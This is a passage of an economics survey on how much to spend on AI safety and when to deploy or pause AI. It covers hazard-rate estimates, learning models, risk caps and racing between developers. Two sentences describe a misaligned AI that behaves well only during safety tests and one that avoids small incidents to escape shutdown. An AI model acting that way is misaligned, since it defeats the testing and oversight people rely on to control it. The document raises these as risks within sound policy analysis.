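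Jones's full model compares the cost of spending with the reduction in risk for many combinations of danger and effectiveness. In most of them, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. The investment newsletter post *preventing the terminator scenario* gives some of the individual results. The best level of spending in the baseline case is about four times what the United States spends on defence. It falls to 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is half as large and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and it rises to 29.5% if future generations count. The range is wide because there is so little evidence on how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. Jones says in Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school that he cannot give an exact figure.

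Jones notes that the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk would be worth about 13% of GDP, far less than the $100,000 per person implied by the value of a life. The gap may be partly because Covid mostly threatened old people, who had fewer years to lose. But the restrictions removed only some of the risk, so the country paid more per unit of risk avoided than these figures suggest. The Covid response shows that large sacrifices are politically possible, at least when the danger is already visible.

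Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. The argument that future generations matter overwhelmingly would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and they think no democratic government could adopt a policy that demanded such sacrifices. Both papers thus avoid the disagreement about future people between Binder's two planners.

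*The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much a planner would pay to eliminate the risk of extinction after an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner conclude that she would pay large amounts even when the risk is small, and that current investment in AI safety is alarmingly low. If no payment can eliminate the risk, she may prefer not to develop the AI. If utility has no upper limit, she may choose to develop it despite the risk, but she would still pay large amounts to eliminate that risk if she could.

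The table shows the largest share of consumption worth giving up for ever to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction, if consumption then grows by 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%. The second column uses the paper's utility function and its implied level of consumption today. The third sets the value of a life-year at 6 years of consumption, as Jones does.

| γ | Payment with the paper's units | Payment if a life-year is worth 6 | Equivalent setback in growth for the third column |
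|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 15% | 0.5 years |
| 1.5 | 99.5% | 34% | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 99.98% | 43% | 1.9 years |

The extreme payments in the second column come from the same choice of units that made this planner so intolerant of risk earlier. With Jones's value of a life-year, the payments are still very large, mainly because growth is so fast. When consumption grows by 30% a year, permanently giving up a third of it sets people back by less than a year and a half.

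A pause of the length shown in the last column would reduce welfare slightly less than the payment, because consumption would stay level during the pause instead of falling. This planner should therefore accept a delay of six months to two years if it would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction, even when the delay postpones 30% growth.

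## Deciding when the hazard rate is unknown

Every calculation so far needs a hazard rate, but nobody has measured one. Jones made up his rates of 1% and 2% a year, even though his planner starts the AI at one rate and not the other. A planner who needs a better number has to start with expert opinion and then decide how to learn more.

### What experts estimate

The most widely cited figures come from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question set no time limit, so turning these figures into a hazard rate requires choosing one. Over a century, 5% corresponds to 0.05% a year, and over a decade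 to 0.5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, also from a 2023 survey, which corresponds to 0.16% a year.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists estimates by well-known individuals, from 10–20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. These people may not mean the same event or the same period. Converting their estimates to hazard rates also widens the relative gap. Over 30 years, a 10% probability is a hazard of 0.35% a year, and 99.9% is 23% a year.

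Some newer estimates have shorter horizons. The Center for AI Safety reported in "AISN #81" (September 2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. The AI Futures Project's figure of 75% covers only the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff. Gan treats that figure as the top of a range and uses 25% for a lower-risk case.

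*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. "Catastrophic" here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a financial threshold that a single severe hurricane can pass.

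| Estimate | Event | Period | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (median of AI researchers, 2023) | extinction or permanent disempowerment | none stated | 0.05% a year if spread over a century |
| 14.4% (mean of AI researchers, 2023) | extinction | 100 years | 0.16% a year |
| over 10% (Hubinger, 2026) | extinction | 10 years | over 1.05% a year |
| over 10% for each of 18 risks (272 experts, 2025) | for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 5 years | over 2.1% a year for each risk |
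| 25% (lower case in Gan) | loss of control over AI | 18 months | 19% a year |
| 75% (AI Futures Project, 2026) | loss of control over AI | 18 months | 92% a year |

Jones's planner would start the AI only if the hazard were below about 1.67% a year. The estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, and the highest is more than a thousand times the lowest.

### What the conversion hides

An average rate does not show when the risk is highest. Hubinger also judges current models to be low-risk, so most of his 10% must fall in later years. If the risk were zero for the first five years, the hazard in the remaining five would be 2.1% a year, twice the average.

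In Gan's version of the takeoff, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. The hazard averages 2.3% a month for the first 15 months and 35% a month after that. A planner who used the overall average of 7.7% a month would put the risk of catastrophe in the first 15 months at 68% instead of 29%, and the risk in the last three, for a world that had survived until then, at 21% instead of 65%. She might therefore stop too early or, much worse, conclude from a safe first year that the remaining months would be equally safe.

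Most estimates also combine the danger of the AI with the chance that anyone builds it. Suppose an expert gives a 10% risk of extinction within a decade, but sees a 50% chance that developers build a dangerous system in that time. The risk if they build it is 20%. If the system would run for only the last three years of the decade, the hazard while it runs is 7.4% a year. Jones's δ is this annual hazard, which is seven times the rate from the simple conversion.

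Experts may also assume that governments and companies will take precautions. When the 272 experts considered a scenario with pragmatic mitigations, the number of risks above the 10% line fell from 18 to 5. A planner who drops a precaution because the experts' estimates are low may therefore raise the risk, since those estimates may have assumed the precaution. The wording of a question can also affect what precautions people assume. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean risk of 50.5% when asked a version of the 2023 question that included the word "unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the changed wording and the audience's choice to attend among the possible reasons for the higher figure.

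### Why an average rate misleads

When experts disagree this much, averaging their hazard rates and treating the result as known overstates the long-run danger. Suppose the hazard is either 0 or 2% a year, with equal odds. The average hazard of 1% gives a 67% chance of surviving 40 years, but the true chance is the average of the two survival probabilities, (1 + e^(−0.8))/2, which is 72%.

The expected hazard also changes as time passes. Half of all possible worlds are dangerous at the start, but catastrophes remove some of them, so the survivors are increasingly likely to be in a safe one. With an unknown rate δ, the expected hazard at date t, given survival, is

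E[δ·e^(−δt)] / E[e^(−δt)],

where E means the average over the possible rates.

| Years survived | Chance of surviving, hazard known to be 1% | Chance of surviving, hazard 0 or 2% | Chance that the hazard is 2%, given survival | Expected hazard, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1% a year |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 45% | 0.90% a year |
| 40 | 67% | 72% | 31% | 0.62% a year |
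| 100 | 37% | 57% | 12% | 0.24% a year |
| 200 | 14% | 51% | 2% | 0.04% a year |

The expected hazard falls even though the AI never becomes safer. Economists use the same mathematics to argue that the discount rate should decline over time when the right rate is unknown.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate can greatly change the stopping decision. With logarithmic utility and Jones's other inputs, a planner who knows the hazard is 1% a year runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% risk of extinction. If she thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, she never stops and accepts a 50% risk, because the longer people survive, the lower the hazard she expects, and it falls faster than her caution grows as they get richer. With γ = 2, the same uncertainty lengthens the best run only from 4.5 to 5 years, because the expected hazard has little time to fall.

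Uncertainty about the hazard can make it worthwhile to start an AI that a planner would reject at a known hazard of 2% a year. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 4%, the average is still 2%, but with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 2%, running the AI forever yields 339 units of welfare, compared with 300 for never starting. The planner has a 50% chance of endless growth, and discounting reduces the weight of the eventual catastrophe in the other case.

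### Why survival is weak evidence

A year without catastrophe lowers the probability of the dangerous case only from 50% to 49.5%. Lowering it to 10% would take 110 years of safe operation. In general, survival is informative only about hazards that would probably have caused a catastrophe already. If the dangerous rate were 7.7% a month, one safe year would lower its probability from 50% to 28%.

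Survival is also of little use for making decisions. Before an extinction, the planner observes only that it hasn't happened, and the extinction that would prove the AI dangerous comes too late for anyone to switch it off. She can therefore work out on the first day what she will believe and do in year 20 if she is still alive. This means she can treat the hazard in the last column of the table as a known, falling hazard, and she gains nothing by deciding later.

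Keller and Rady (2015) show in *Breakdowns* how the problem changes when people survive a failure. They study users who choose between a safe machine with known costs and a risky one that may break down often or rarely. Their example is the lithium-ion battery. Airbus went back to an older type of battery for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787.

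In the simplest version of their model, a good machine never fails, so a single breakdown proves the machine is bad, and everyone returns to the safe one. Each day without a breakdown makes users more confident that the machine is good. If their confidence is below a cutoff, they won't try the machine at all.

Suppose the safe machine costs 1 unit a year. The risky one costs nothing if it is good, but if it is bad it breaks down every two years on average, at a cost of 10 units each time. Someone who looked only at immediate costs would use the risky machine if the chance of its being bad were below 20%. At a discount rate of 5%, a planner who takes learning into account would try it even if that chance were 73%, because a bad machine would probably break down only once before she switched to the safe one. She would not accept such a high chance if the first breakdown could kill everyone.

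Keller and Rady also find that users experiment at more pessimistic beliefs when they can see one another's results. But in their model, each breakdown harms only the user who suffers it.

### Whether smaller incidents reveal the larger risk

The planner could try to estimate the hazard of extinction from AI accidents that people survive. This means multiplying the rate of serious incidents by the chance that each becomes a catastrophe, but nobody has data on that chance. After T years without an extinction, a standard 95% confidence limit rules out only hazards above about 3/T a year, so four years of records would still allow any hazard up to 0.75 a year. The limit is the same whether the records contain ten incidents or ten thousand, because more incidents lower the estimated chance that each one escalates but raise the incident rate by the same factor.

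Another approach is to extrapolate from how quickly incidents become rarer as they become more severe. Suppose one AI accident a year kills at least 100 people. If accidents ten times as deadly are three times as rare, one that kills 8 billion people would happen about once in 6,000 years. If they are ten times as rare, it would happen once in 80 million years. A few years of data on smaller accidents could hardly establish which pattern holds for accidents that large, and a takeover by a misaligned AI might not follow the same pattern as other accidents.

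Incidents are most useful when the planner has specific hypotheses about what causes them. In a second version of Keller and Rady's model, a good machine also fails occasionally, so each breakdown is a clue but not proof. Suppose that an AI with an extinction hazard of 2% a year also causes three serious but survivable incidents a year, while a safe AI causes one. Starting from even odds, the planner's belief after one year depends on how many incidents she sees:

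| Incidents in the first year | Chance that the AI is the dangerous kind |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 79% |

A year with no small incidents is as reassuring here as 100 years of survival, but this depends on the assumed incident rates of three and one. If both kinds of AI cause equally many small incidents, the planner learns nothing from counting them. If a dangerous AI avoids small incidents because they would lead people to switch it off, a year without them is evidence that the AI is dangerous.

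### Learning by waiting

The planner may also learn about the AI without using it widely. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives this as a reason for slow adoption. In its model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology turns out to have disastrous uses with probability μ, which starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ of 5% a year, so after 20 years on average.

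As time passes without a disaster, the planner lowers μ according to Bayes' rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

This is the survival calculation again, except that the timing of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Holding back therefore does not prevent the disaster, but it limits the damage, because each sector that has switched has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption.

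Let Q be the output a sector would have with the new technology and Q0 its output with the old one, growing at rates g and g0. In a sector where a disaster would do damage worth D times output, the planner adopts the new technology when

Q − Q0 > μλη · [Q0/(ρ − g0) + (D − 1)·Q/(ρ − g)],

where η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The left side is this year's extra output. The right side is this year's chance of being trapped by a disaster, multiplied by the discounted loss from being trapped.

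Acemoglu and Lensman set D between 1 and 5, the discount rate at 4% and old growth at 2%. Their condition then gives the following dates:

| Growth with the new technology | First sector adopts | Half of sectors have adopted | All sectors have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, because the most vulnerable sectors switch only once the planner is nearly certain that no disaster is coming. More surprisingly, full adoption takes longer when the technology is better. Damage from a disaster is proportional to what the technology can do, so faster growth also makes the potential damage grow faster. Faster growth also makes the loss from a delay smaller relative to the benefits, most of which lie in the distant future. If damage is smaller than the output the technology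 produces, better technology should instead spread sooner.

The dates depend on inputs no more certain than Jones's. Acemoglu and Lensman obtained the 20% by doubling the median from an expert survey, to allow for misuse that falls short of extinction. They also assume people are risk-neutral, which requires a growth rate below the discount rate, so the model cannot represent 10% growth at a 4% discount rate. The model also leaves out extinction, since the economy continues after the disaster. Their argument is most convincing for harms such as disinformation or cyberattacks.

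### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), argues that the case for delay depends on the assumption of "lab learning", his term for time alone revealing the harm. If the harm appears only when people use the AI, people learn nothing about it by waiting.

Gans's model has two periods. In each, the planner chooses what share of the possible uses to adopt. Every unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. If the planner adopts a share x in the first period and the AI is harmful, she finds out with probability x. Full adoption therefore settles the question, while no adoption leaves her as ignorant as before. If her initial probability of harm is μ and she sees no harm, it becomes

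μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

Suppose, for example, that damage is three times the benefit and that welfare in the second period counts 90% as much as welfare in the first. The table gives the best first-period adoption. In the last column, a laboratory has a 50% chance of discovering the harm by the second period, whatever the planner adopts.

| Initial probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
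|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | full | full | full | full |
| 30% | full | full | 59% | none |
| 35% | none | full | 46% | none |
| 45% | none | full | none | none |
| 55% | none | none | none | none |

If the planner can reverse adoption, she accepts a probability of harm of up to 49%, compared with 33% without learning. She expects to lose on the first period, but she gains the chance to continue with an AI that has proved harmless. (The January 2024 version prints a minus sign in the formula for this limit, where its own payoffs imply a plus.)

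If the planner can't reverse adoption, learning makes her more cautious when she is optimistic and bolder when she is pessimistic. At 30% she holds back part of the technology in case the part she adopts proves harmful, while at 35% she adopts just under half of it to find out whether it is harmful. This is the clearest case for limited deployment, but it holds over a narrower range of probabilities than Gans suggests. Under his formula, she would adopt some of the technology at any probability below 42%, but above about 37.5% she does better by never adopting.

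Lab learning doesn't affect the first-period decision if adoption is reversible, and can only favour delay if adoption is irreversible. Gans notes that laboratories are good at testing for direct effects but may miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour. For example, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change society once everyone uses it.

Gans's case for faster adoption requires that people survive the first signs of harm and can respond to them. That is a reasonable assumption for job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which he mainly writes about. If the first sign of harm might be extinction, full adoption is no longer a useful experiment.

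### When to wait and when to start

Jones's model shows how reversibility and the level of danger combine. In the earlier example, the AI's hazard is either 0 or 2% a year, utility is logarithmic, the discount rate is 2%, and growth is 10% with the AI and zero without it. Suppose a laboratory will discover the true hazard in ten years, whether or not the AI is running.

| Plan | Welfare if the hazard is 0 | Welfare if the hazard is 2% | Expected welfare |
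|---|---|---|---|
| Never start | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Start now, with no way to stop | 550 | 213 | 381 |
| Wait for the result, then start only if the AI is safe | 505 | 300 | 402 |
| Start now and stop if the result is bad | 550 | 288 | 419 |

If the planner can't switch the AI off, she should wait for a conclusive result, even if it takes up to 21 years. If she can switch it off, she should start now, even though this brings a 9% risk of extinction before the result arrives. The growth she would lose by waiting if the AI is safe outweighs the danger of starting if it isn't.

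Doubling the dangerous rate to 4% makes waiting better even if the AI can be switched off. Starting now and stopping after a bad result is then worth 395, while waiting is worth 402. The expected hazard on the first day is 2%, above the 1.67% at which growth stops being worth the risk. So a coming test is a reason to wait if the AI is hard to switch off, or if it is too dangerous to run in the meantime. Limited use is better when only use can reveal the danger, provided early failures are small and people can still withdraw the AI afterwards.

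### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm chooses the level of a technology at each date and can never lower it. Information arrives both as the level rises and as time passes. The two kinds can interact, as when a side effect becomes visible only after people have used the technology at a large scale for several years. An earlier related paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considered only information from developing the technology further.

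The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may care less about harm to others or gain more than others from success. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that she can still get the best possible guarantee in two steps:

1. She works out how fast she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information.
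2. She forbids the firm to exceed that level at each date, and revises the limit as she learns more.

The limit works because the firm errs only by going too fast. A firm that wants to exceed the limit may be ignoring harm to others, so the regulator stops it. A firm that goes slower must have some reason for caution, and since it tends to care less about harm than society does, society would want to be cautious too. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't and goes as fast as the limit allows, which leaves society no worse off than if the regulator had chosen the path.

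If technology has finitely many levels, this is also the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and would never later make the regulator want to replace it with a better one. This matters because a firm may otherwise speed up or slow down to influence future rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the result still holds if waiting also gives people time to make a harmful technology safe.

The guarantee covers what the firm knows and wants, but it doesn't remove uncertainty about the hazard, so the regulator still has to start with a probability that the technology is harmful and an idea of what she may learn about it. If one regulator starts with a hazard of 0.16% a year and another with 19%, they would set very different limits, and each would have the best guarantee by her own estimate. The model also assumes that the harm depends on how far the firm has scaled up, so a step hazard that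 applies while the firm is developing the next system would need separate treatment.

### Testing before the launch

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI at once or test it in a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator releases or withdraws the AI. Bostrom analyzes a related policy for superintelligence, in which the planner can repeat the tests while researchers make the system safer.

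When AGI becomes available, the planner in his model doesn't know how dangerous it is. The chance that an immediate launch would cause a catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and she thinks each equally likely. Safety work then reduces the risk on the schedule described earlier, quickly in the first months and slowly after that. Each time the risk falls by another 20% of its remaining level, researchers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

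A pass makes the lower risk levels more likely, and a failure makes the higher ones more likely. The table applies Bostrom's rules to the schedule in which AGI is available now.

| Tests completed | Time since AGI became available | Expected risk without test results | Expected risk if every test was a pass | Expected risk if every test was a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
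| 1 | 2 months | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| 2 | 7 months | 32% | 13% | 56% |
| 3 | 20 months | 26% | 8.5% | 47% |

The fourth test would come only after about six years, because progress slows and tests depend on progress. The planner therefore learns most of what it can in the first two years.

Because so much depends on the test results, Bostrom's planner chooses a rule for responding to them instead of a launch date. Bostrom finds the best rule by working backwards from the end. At each moment, the planner compares launching with waiting for more safety work and perhaps another test, given everything she has seen. Under this rule, she launches earlier than the best fixed pause would allow if the system keeps passing, and later if it keeps failing. The average wait is usually short, and she typically launches within a year or two unless the system was very dangerous to begin with.

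Bostrom says the tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. After three passes in a row, there is still a 6% chance that the system began in one of the three most dangerous groups, and that chance accounts for a third of the remaining risk. Bostrom finds that testing raises expected utility by only a small percentage, partly because he assumes tests are infrequent and imprecise. He adds that real tests could also help researchers decide what to work on next.

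His most important assumption is that a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to fail a test, and that each test gives it a fresh chance to fail. A misaligned AI that recognised the tests and behaved well during them would pass every time, so the planner would learn almost nothing from repeated passes about the danger she most needs to detect. The tests are also useless if the people in charge launch the system regardless of the results, as a developer with a rival close behind may be tempted to do.

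## Monthly risk limits and competition between developers

No single planner controls AI development. Several companies build competing systems, and governments can influence them only through rules they can enforce. In 2026, some proposals began to apply hazard rates directly by limiting the risk of catastrophe a company may add each month.

### A cap on each company's monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four ways for the US government to slow the most advanced AI development. It could order a temporary pause. It could require companies to spend minimum shares of their computing power on serving customers and on published safety research. It could stop them from using their newest models, such as those less than nine months old, to do AI research. Or it could cap risk directly, for example by requiring each company to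 add less than 1% of existential risk per month. The group considers this last option the best but also the hardest to carry out well.

The government would designate several outside organisations as assessors and give them the same access to a company's systems that its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the risk for a coming period, because a record without failures is weak evidence of safety when the first failure could be irrecoverable. A weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company, would determine whether the company was within the limit.

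A cap on risk lets companies choose how to comply. They could slow down, use less efficient but safer algorithms, monitor their models more closely, or withdraw a model they caught misbehaving. A fixed limit on research computing is cruder. The AI Futures Project objects that such a limit provides most of the extra time early on, when models are weak and the time is worth least.

The 1% comes from a rough calculation. The group assumes that three leading companies take part and that the rule lowers the total risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. A 40% probability is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 per company, which equals 1% a month for 17 months. If the companies stretched the takeoff from 18 to 30 months, each company's average risk would have to be about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. The legal maximum would be higher than the average because the early months are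 probably less dangerous than the later ones.

A 1% monthly risk is huge by the standards of other industries. The group compares it with American aviation rules, which allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Spread evenly over a month, a 1% risk is about 14 in a million per hour, or 14,000 times the aviation limit.

### What a monthly cap says about total risk

A cap on the hazard rate limits the total risk only if the number of months and companies is also limited. The next table shows the probability of catastrophe if every company stays exactly at a cap of 1% a month.

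| Time at the limit | One company | Three companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11% | 30% | 45% |
| 30 months | 26% | 59% | 78% |
| 60 months | 45% | 83% | 95% |

Total risk can still grow under a monthly cap, because companies that slow down to meet the cap may spend more months at it, and each new company gets its own allowance. A budget for cumulative hazard would avoid both problems, but regulators would have to divide it among companies and decide what happens when a company uses up its share.

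The figures in the table are upper limits, and a cap can greatly reduce risk even when the total it permits is alarming. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* studies a combined hazard ceiling of 4.9% a month for three companies, or about 1.6% each. Over 30 months, this ceiling would permit a total risk of 77%, slightly more than the 75% in the scenario with no rule. But without a rule, the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13 and climbs to 1.2 a month, at which a single month would carry a 70% risk, compared with 4.8% at the ceiling. The rule removes the peak at the end of the takeoff, where most of the danger lies, and companies that comply spend much of the earlier period well below the limit.

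### Keeping the cap without losing the lead

A government that slows its own companies may worry about foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Gan therefore adds a second requirement to the monthly risk limit, that no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. Whether a regulator can meet both requirements depends on how quickly safety research lowers the hazard.

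The central calculation has four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the strongest model at the end of the takeoff would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If companies put all their computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and may take 12 months longer, which makes 30 months available.

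There seems to be time to spare, but the 2.9-month figure is an untested judgment. The table applies the same formula to other assumptions.

| Assumption | Final hazard as a multiple of the ceiling | Halvings needed | Minimum time for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 57 | 5.8 | 17 months |
| Ceiling of exactly 1% a month per company | 94 | 6.6 | 19 months |
| Full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, same ceiling | 12 | 3.6 | 11 months |
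| Safety research half as productive | 57 | 5.8 | 34 months |

In the last case, no rule can fulfil both promises. The limit is 0.57 of the assumed productivity, at which the research would take all 30 months. Even that limit is too optimistic, because it leaves no computing power to develop the models.

### Learning first and developing later

Looking for a plan that works in practice, Gan then proposes that companies stop improving their models for a year and devote all their computing power to safety research. After that, they would follow the original path of development exactly 12 months late.

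The plan depends on the growth of computing power, which doubles every six months in the scenario. At full speed, a company spends half of its computing power on making models more capable. A year later it has four times as much computing power, so the same research takes an eighth of the total. The company can put the other seven eighths into safety while it improves capabilities at the original speed.

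This plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. This minimum is higher than 0.57 because development uses some of the computing power, and because training each new model adds a step hazard as large as the state hazard, which takes one more halving to offset.

The plan leaves a catastrophe risk of 2% at the assumed research productivity and 8% if productivity is only 0.69. Full-speed development carries a risk of 75% in the main scenario. Comparing the 8% with this 75% understates the improvement, because under the paper's formulas the full-speed risk would also rise, to about 88%, at a productivity of 0.69.

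This level of safety leaves customers without any AI services for 30 months. They lose all the value of those services over two years but only 13% over five years, because computing power grows so fast that most of the services come in the later years. If a regulator had enough evidence to rule out any productivity below the assumed level, companies would need to spend only 7.5 months on pure safety research, and customers would lose 4.1% of the services over five years. The total risk at the assumed productivity would then be 8% instead of 2%, because companies would do just enough to stay under the ceiling.

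The AI Futures Project, the scenario's original source, judged that good regulation could lower the risk to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. Gan gets a much lower risk, 8% or less, from a similar delay. Most of the difference comes from two assumptions: that raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 100% makes learning 2.7 times as fast, and that everything researchers learn from the weakest model protects people equally well from the strongest. If half of this knowledge lost its value as models became stronger, the plan would need research to be more productive than the scenario assumes.

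Companies in the model sell nothing for two and a half years, yet their computing power keeps doubling on schedule. Investors or the government would have to pay for that growth.

### Why a late pause can't repair a breach

At full speed, companies exceed the monthly risk limit shortly after month 13. If they pause in month 14, safety research during the pause can lower only future hazards. People have already been exposed to the excess risk, so the promise to stay under the limit remains broken even if no catastrophe occurred.

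A pause late in the takeoff can also add more risk than it removes. If safety research continues at its usual share, any pause that starts after about month 16 does this.

Starting early may not be enough to meet the monthly limit either. In the same scenario, a 12-month pause at the start that moves all computing power from capability research to safety research lowers the total risk from 75% at full speed to 15%, but still breaks the legal monthly ceiling near the end of the takeoff. Staying under the ceiling would take 17 months of such research, five more than the deadline allows.

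The ceiling can also make companies choose a more dangerous plan. Gan considers a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, while half of the early knowledge loses its value. The best 12-month pause then begins after nine months and leaves a total risk of 27%. Under a looser ceiling of 15% a month, that pause comes too early to keep the final models' risk within the limit, so companies have to wait until month 13.5, and the total risk rises to 32%. The ceiling lowers the worst monthly risk but raises the total, which is a good argument for limiting cumulative hazard as well.

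Regulators may prefer to limit the use of computing power because they can observe it more easily than risk. Such a rule makes the delay predictable but not the gain in safety, whereas a ceiling on monthly risk limits the risk but leaves the delay uncertain. In the simulations, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Fixed shares of computing power cause the same delay in every case, but if safety research achieves nothing, the delay only adds state hazard. In that case, minimum shares for customers and safety would raise the total risk by 5 percentage points, and a rule against using recent models for research would raise it by 17.

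### Why competing developers go faster than they would together

All of this assumes that companies follow the rules. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan asks what they do if each sets its own speed. Three identical companies choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three businesses combined. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win the prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

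The incentive to race appears when a company considers finishing one month later. It will accept the delay if this lowers the cumulative hazard by enough to make up for what it loses:

- If all three companies delay together, they lose only a month's discounting, so a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough.
- If each decides alone, it ignores the harm that a catastrophe would do to the other two. It counts only a third of the benefit of slowing down, which raises the required reduction to 0.75 points.
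- A company that slows down alone also becomes less likely to win the prize. This adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

In general, with N companies, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a sensitivity κ of the odds to each month's lead, a company stops slowing down when another month would save less than

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π.

Companies that act together set their risk threshold using r alone. A racing company's threshold is 33 times as high, which greatly affects development.

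| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
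| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is the one the companies would choose to maximize their joint profit if they could bind each other to it. It leaves out everyone else's lives and customers' gains from better AI, so it is not a recommendation for society. Even so, the companies would cut their research share under it by a factor of more than 800.

The 18 months are an input to the model, because Gan chose the sensitivity of the prize so that racing companies would reproduce the AI Futures Project's full-speed takeoff. The model's own result is an estimate of how much slower the same companies would go if they could cooperate.

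The estimate of 69 months should not be taken literally, because it assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months for almost six years, a 2,900-fold increase, and that no foreign company overtakes in the meantime. With a delay of at most a year, the common rule leaves a risk of 47%, compared with 2% in Gan's other paper with the same productivity and delay. In these models, how companies use a year's delay matters more than the delay itself. The companies here keep only 5% of their computing power in safety research, whereas the learn-first plan moves nearly all of it there.

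More safety research helps less when companies are free to race. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk of catastrophe under a common rule on speed would fall from 5.8% to 4.1%. Without that rule, the risk would still be 54%, down from 75%, partly because safer development gives companies less reason to slow down. They would raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, leaving none for customers.

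One company's restraint also achieves little. If it alone adopted the common-rule share, its rivals would slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That is about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three. Each company would gain by breaking a voluntary agreement on speed, so someone would have to enforce it.

Gan finds one other way to end the race. If every company published all its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's work would speed up all of them equally. They would then slow down to the same pace as under a common rule. What companies call open source today falls far short of this, because they publish late and keep some research private. Published methods would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

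### If the full-speed risk is 25%

Many experts think 75% is far too high, so Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25%.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Reduction from cooperating | 69 points | 21 points |
| Hazard reduction a racing company demands for a month's delay | 8.3 points | 1.7 points |
| The same, compared with a common rule | 33 times | 6.9 times |
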